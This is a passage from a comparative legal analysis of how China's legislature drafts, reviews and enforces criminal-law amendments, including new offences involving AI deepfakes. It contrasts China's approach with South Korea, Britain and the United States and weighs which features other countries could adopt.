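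Amendment XII shows how a few extra months can change a bill. It extended three crimes of self-dealing from managers of state companies to managers of private ones. The legislature's gazette (2024) records the changes. After the first reading, the drafters limited the offence of running a competing business to cases that caused the private company heavy losses. They also required a breach of "laws, administrative regulations or the company's articles of association". At the second reading, on the afternoon of 25 December 2023, some members objected to the reference to articles of association, which would have let a private company's own rules help to define a crime. The Constitution and Law Committee met that evening, and the text that the Standing Committee voted on four days later omitted the reference. Members also won a two-month delay before the law took effect.

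### Who drafts, tables and votes

The Legislative Affairs Commission drafts nearly every bill that the Council of Chairpersons submits, including the recent amendments to the criminal code. Fan (2018), in *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"*, reports that the commission has more than 200 staff, most of them unelected civil servants, and a criminal-law office that dates from 1983. Most Standing Committee members serve part-time, and the committee usually meets every two months.

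Members discuss a bill in small groups and cannot move their own amendments. NPC Observer's *FAQs* explain that only the Constitution and Law Committee can put a revised text before the legislature. That committee has 19 members and no staff, so it relies on the commission to collect comments, summarise them and suggest changes. Some Chinese scholars whom Fan cites think this lets the commission filter out views that the leadership dislikes. The commission also attracts lobbyists. A former deputy director named banks among the strong players who influence the agenda, and AI companies would presumably try to influence it too.

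Party control begins at the planning stage. The Party leadership approves the five-year legislative plans, and the Standing Committee's own Party group approves the annual ones. The 2026 plan requires officials to report major legislative questions to the Party centre and ask for instructions. The first guiding idea in the official explanation of Amendment IX was a "correct political orientation". Shen told members in 2023 that Amendment XII would turn the Party's decisions into law.

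The drafters of Amendment XII worked with the Party's discipline and political-legal commissions, the Supreme People's Court, the procuratorate, the police and justice ministries, and the national business federation. They submitted the bill only after reaching a consensus. Shen said the commission had left out some other proposals because opinions still differed.

The votes are lopsided because the institutions that could have blocked a bill have already given their views by the time members vote. Amendment IX passed by 153 to 2 with 4 abstentions, and the 2018 amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law by 170 to 0 with 2 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*. Tallies are becoming harder to find. Officials used to announce them at press conferences after each session, but press conferences before the session have largely replaced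 those. NPC Observer lists no tally for Amendment XI.

Public pressure can still change a text. In 2023 a draft law on minor offences would have punished clothing or speech that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese people". The commission received almost 126,000 comments on the bill, and later drafts dropped the wording. Yang and colleagues compared 133 bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023. They found that public concern and Party attention each led to more changes to a bill, while divisions among government departments led to fewer.

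### How one centre steers a crime

In China the same group of institutions can change a crime's wording, its threshold and how often prosecutors use it. The final report on Amendment XII called for the relevant departments to promptly set standards for conviction and sentencing. The court and the procuratorate, which normally set these standards, had helped prepare the bill.

Officials also explain new crimes directly to the agencies that will rely on them. Ten days after Amendment IX took effect, the central internet regulator called a meeting where Lei Jianbin of the commission's criminal-law office explained the network offences. Discussing the platform offence, he called criminal law the last barrier and said that curbing online crime really depended on effective regulation (浙江在线, 2015).

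The assisting offence shows that China's central authorities can both raise and lower prosecutions for a crime without a vote. An interpretation and a police campaign sharply increased prosecutions after 2019, and new guidance sharply reduced them in 2025. A country where courts, prosecutors and police answer to different bodies could hardly have produced such a rise, and would have found it hard to reverse one so quickly.

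Defendants such as Chen and Zhu, who lent bank cards to relatives, had to wait for the same institutions to notice the problem. They could not ask a court to strike down the article, because no Chinese court has that power.

### Review without a constitutional court

Once a Chinese statute passes, it is not formally open to constitutional review. The Legislative Affairs Commission examines bills beforehand, so the office that drafts a new crime and the office that checks it belong to the same body. Huang Mingtao, a scholar whom Fan cites, finds that these checks help bills pass more often than they hinder them, if they hinder them at all.

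The commission does review rules below statutes, namely government regulations, local legislation and judicial interpretations, through a process known as recording and review. Any citizen can request a review. The commission's opinions do not bind the body that issued the rule, but that body has generally complied. It does so because the Standing Committee could annul the rule, although the Standing Committee has never done this.

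Citizens and organisations made a record 6,705 requests for review in 2025, according to Changhao Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026). The commission's annual report disclosed 11 cases in which rules failed review. Shanghai repealed a rule that denied permanent residence to applicants with any criminal record. A provincial high court withdrew a document that let judges restart the deadline for deciding a civil or administrative case whenever the parties changed. When Chongqing's rail rules seemed to make voluntary local sign standards compulsory, the commission asked the city only to interpret the provision in line with national law.

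This process could in principle help defendants. A lawyer could ask the commission to review the 2013 interpretation on online rumours, which dropped the word "place" from the legislature's definition of creating disturbances. But the commission chooses which cases to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 6,705 requests succeeded. If a request fails, the person who made it cannot appeal to a court. The 2026 plan includes research on a dedicated law for the process. Such a law could improve the procedure, but statutes would remain exempt from review unless the legislature decided otherwise.

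### Two chambers, federal units and constitutional courts

South Korea is the most useful comparison because it shares China's advantages of a single-chamber legislature and one criminal law for the whole country. Unlike China, it has competing parties and a Constitutional Court. It passed its deepfake amendment in about a month, so a country can add a crime quickly without one party controlling the legislature, at least when the main parties agree.

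South Korea's Constitutional Court offers a check that China lacks, although it does not intervene easily. In June 2026 it upheld the five-year minimum sentence for distributing child sexual abuse material made with virtual images for profit, as 박 (2026) reports in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"* ("Five Years or More for Virtual Child Abuse Material Is Constitutional"). In July a panel of the court dismissed a complaint against the new ban on spreading false and manipulated information without considering its merits, because the complaint did not meet the formal requirements (Segye Ilbo, 2026). Later drafters can learn what the law may do even from a judgment that upholds it.

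A second chamber usually slows a bill, but it can also improve it or add to it. In Britain, the ban on nudification tools began with an amendment by Baroness Bertin in the House of Lords. An individual member of China's Standing Committee could not have proposed such an amendment. However, Britain does not guarantee that an offence will take effect soon after both chambers have agreed to it. The offence of creating fake intimate images did not take effect for almost eight months.

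Federal and devolved systems lose uniformity. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake in Texas without sharing it can go to prison, while the same act is not a crime under US federal law. Companies have to follow several definitions, and victims' protection depends on where they live. But legislators can see how each version works before they copy it. China has only one text in force at a time, so it discovered the faults in its rules on assisting network crime by prosecuting people across the country.

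### Which parts of the method transfer

| Feature of the Chinese method | Works without central control? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow additions to an existing text | Yes | None needed |
| Later consolidation | In part | Law commissions, model codes, review dates |
| Thresholds set centrally after the vote | Poorly | Thresholds in the statute, or in regulations that the legislature approves |
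| Nationwide changes in prosecution policy | Only where one body prosecutes | Published charging guidance |
| Dropping crimes that are no longer needed | In part | Expiry clauses |

Narrow additions are the part of China's approach that transfers best to other countries. Italy, South Korea and Britain each added deepfake offences to an existing statute, and none has a legislature like China's. This works when drafters can describe the act completely, as with implanting an edited embryo or supplying a nudification tool. Someone must also check that the new offence fits the rest of the law, a step that is easy to neglect, as Italy's two drafting errors show.

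Consolidation is harder everywhere. China took 15 years to rewrite its code even though the Party controlled the process, and scholars such as Liang, who finds some later clauses unclear, already want another revision. Other countries can give the work to a permanent expert body. The Law Commission for England and Wales, created in 1965 to review and simplify the law, published a draft criminal code in 1989, but Parliament never enacted it. The commission has done better with single subjects. Its 2022 report on intimate images contributed to the offences created in 2023. In the United States, the Model Penal Code, published by a private body of lawyers in 1962, led more than thirty states to revise their criminal codes. A respected model can therefore partly substitute for a central legislature, but only if local legislators choose to use it.

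Centrally set thresholds are the feature of China's approach that would be hardest to transfer. Suppose a federal country copied the Chinese style and enacted a one-sentence provision punishing anyone who makes a sexual deepfake of another person with up to three years in prison "if the circumstances are serious". In China, the supreme court and the procuratorate would publish numerical thresholds for "serious", perhaps a number of images or an amount of profit. In the federal country, one trial judge might convict someone for a single image of a classmate, while another might acquit a man who made forty images of a stranger. The highest court would consider the question only when someone appealed, perhaps years later, and it might find the provision too vague to enforce.

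The remedy is to put the threshold in the law. England's offence has no "serious circumstances" requirement, so making one image is enough. Where a number has to change often, a legislature can define the crime itself and delegate the number. For Britain's drug-driving offence, Parliament defined the crime, and ministers set the limit for each drug in regulations that both Houses have to approve. This is slower than a Chinese interpretation, but drivers can look up the limit before they drive, and the people who set it do not prosecute them.

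Published guidance can reproduce some of China's control over prosecutors. The Crown Prosecution Service can change its charging policy for all of England and Wales, much as China's procuratorate helped to do in 2025. It does not control the police or the courts, so it could more easily discourage charges against people like Lin, the delivery worker who rented out his bank card, than produce a campaign against them. That seems a good limit. In the United States, more than two thousand local prosecutors' offices, most with elected heads, set their own priorities, and no national body could discourage such charges or produce such a campaign.

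Expiry clauses would suit offences that lawmakers expect to need only for a time. Wang Hanbin saw the foreign-exchange crime this way, and Ye sees the embryo offence this way, but China wrote an end date into neither. The American record with such clauses is mixed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. Its 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find also had an end date, but Congress has renewed that ban repeatedly. The 2013 renewal left the text unchanged, although people could by then print plastic guns at home.

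A review date is milder because the law stays in force, but a named body must report on it after, say, three years. China's Legislation Law already provides for evaluations after enactment, which the Legislative Affairs Commission organises. For AI offences, the choice of reviewer probably matters more than the exact date, since a drafting office has little reason to find fault with its own text.

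### For and against copying China

The best argument for copying China's approach is that other countries already do most of what made the Chinese additions useful. The embryo article defines a forbidden act in one sentence, and any parliament could pass it. Party control did not make it quick. Control mattered most in the 1983 campaign and the surge of bank-card cases, and it produced the worst results there, so a country without it loses less than it might seem.

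The best argument against copying China's approach is that many Chinese offences can be short only because other institutions fill in the details. A legislature that copied the text would adopt the phrase "serious circumstances" without the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate to define it. Those institutions can also correct a bad threshold in a few months, while a parliament may need years to find time for an amendment. Elected politicians also have much less to gain from fixing an offence than from creating one after a scandal.

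Hung Chin-fu (2026), a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, raises a related objection in *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊* ("The Impact of China's Adding AI to the Cybersecurity Law on Democracy, the Rule of Law and Human Rights"). He argues that open wording gives regulators unchecked discretion in a country without independent courts or a free press. He also worries that China will export this kind of law. He is criticising a regulatory article, but his objection applies more strongly to crimes, because courts can imprison people under a vague offence.

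These objections apply strongly to the Chinese drafting style but much less to adding offences one at a time. A legislature that writes out the act, the mental element and the threshold can add a crime of making sexual deepfakes without needing a central authority or an AI statute. It could not add a crime of careless AI development in the same way, because that crime depends on rules about how to build and test a model, which neither a single article nor a court's list of numerical thresholds can supply.
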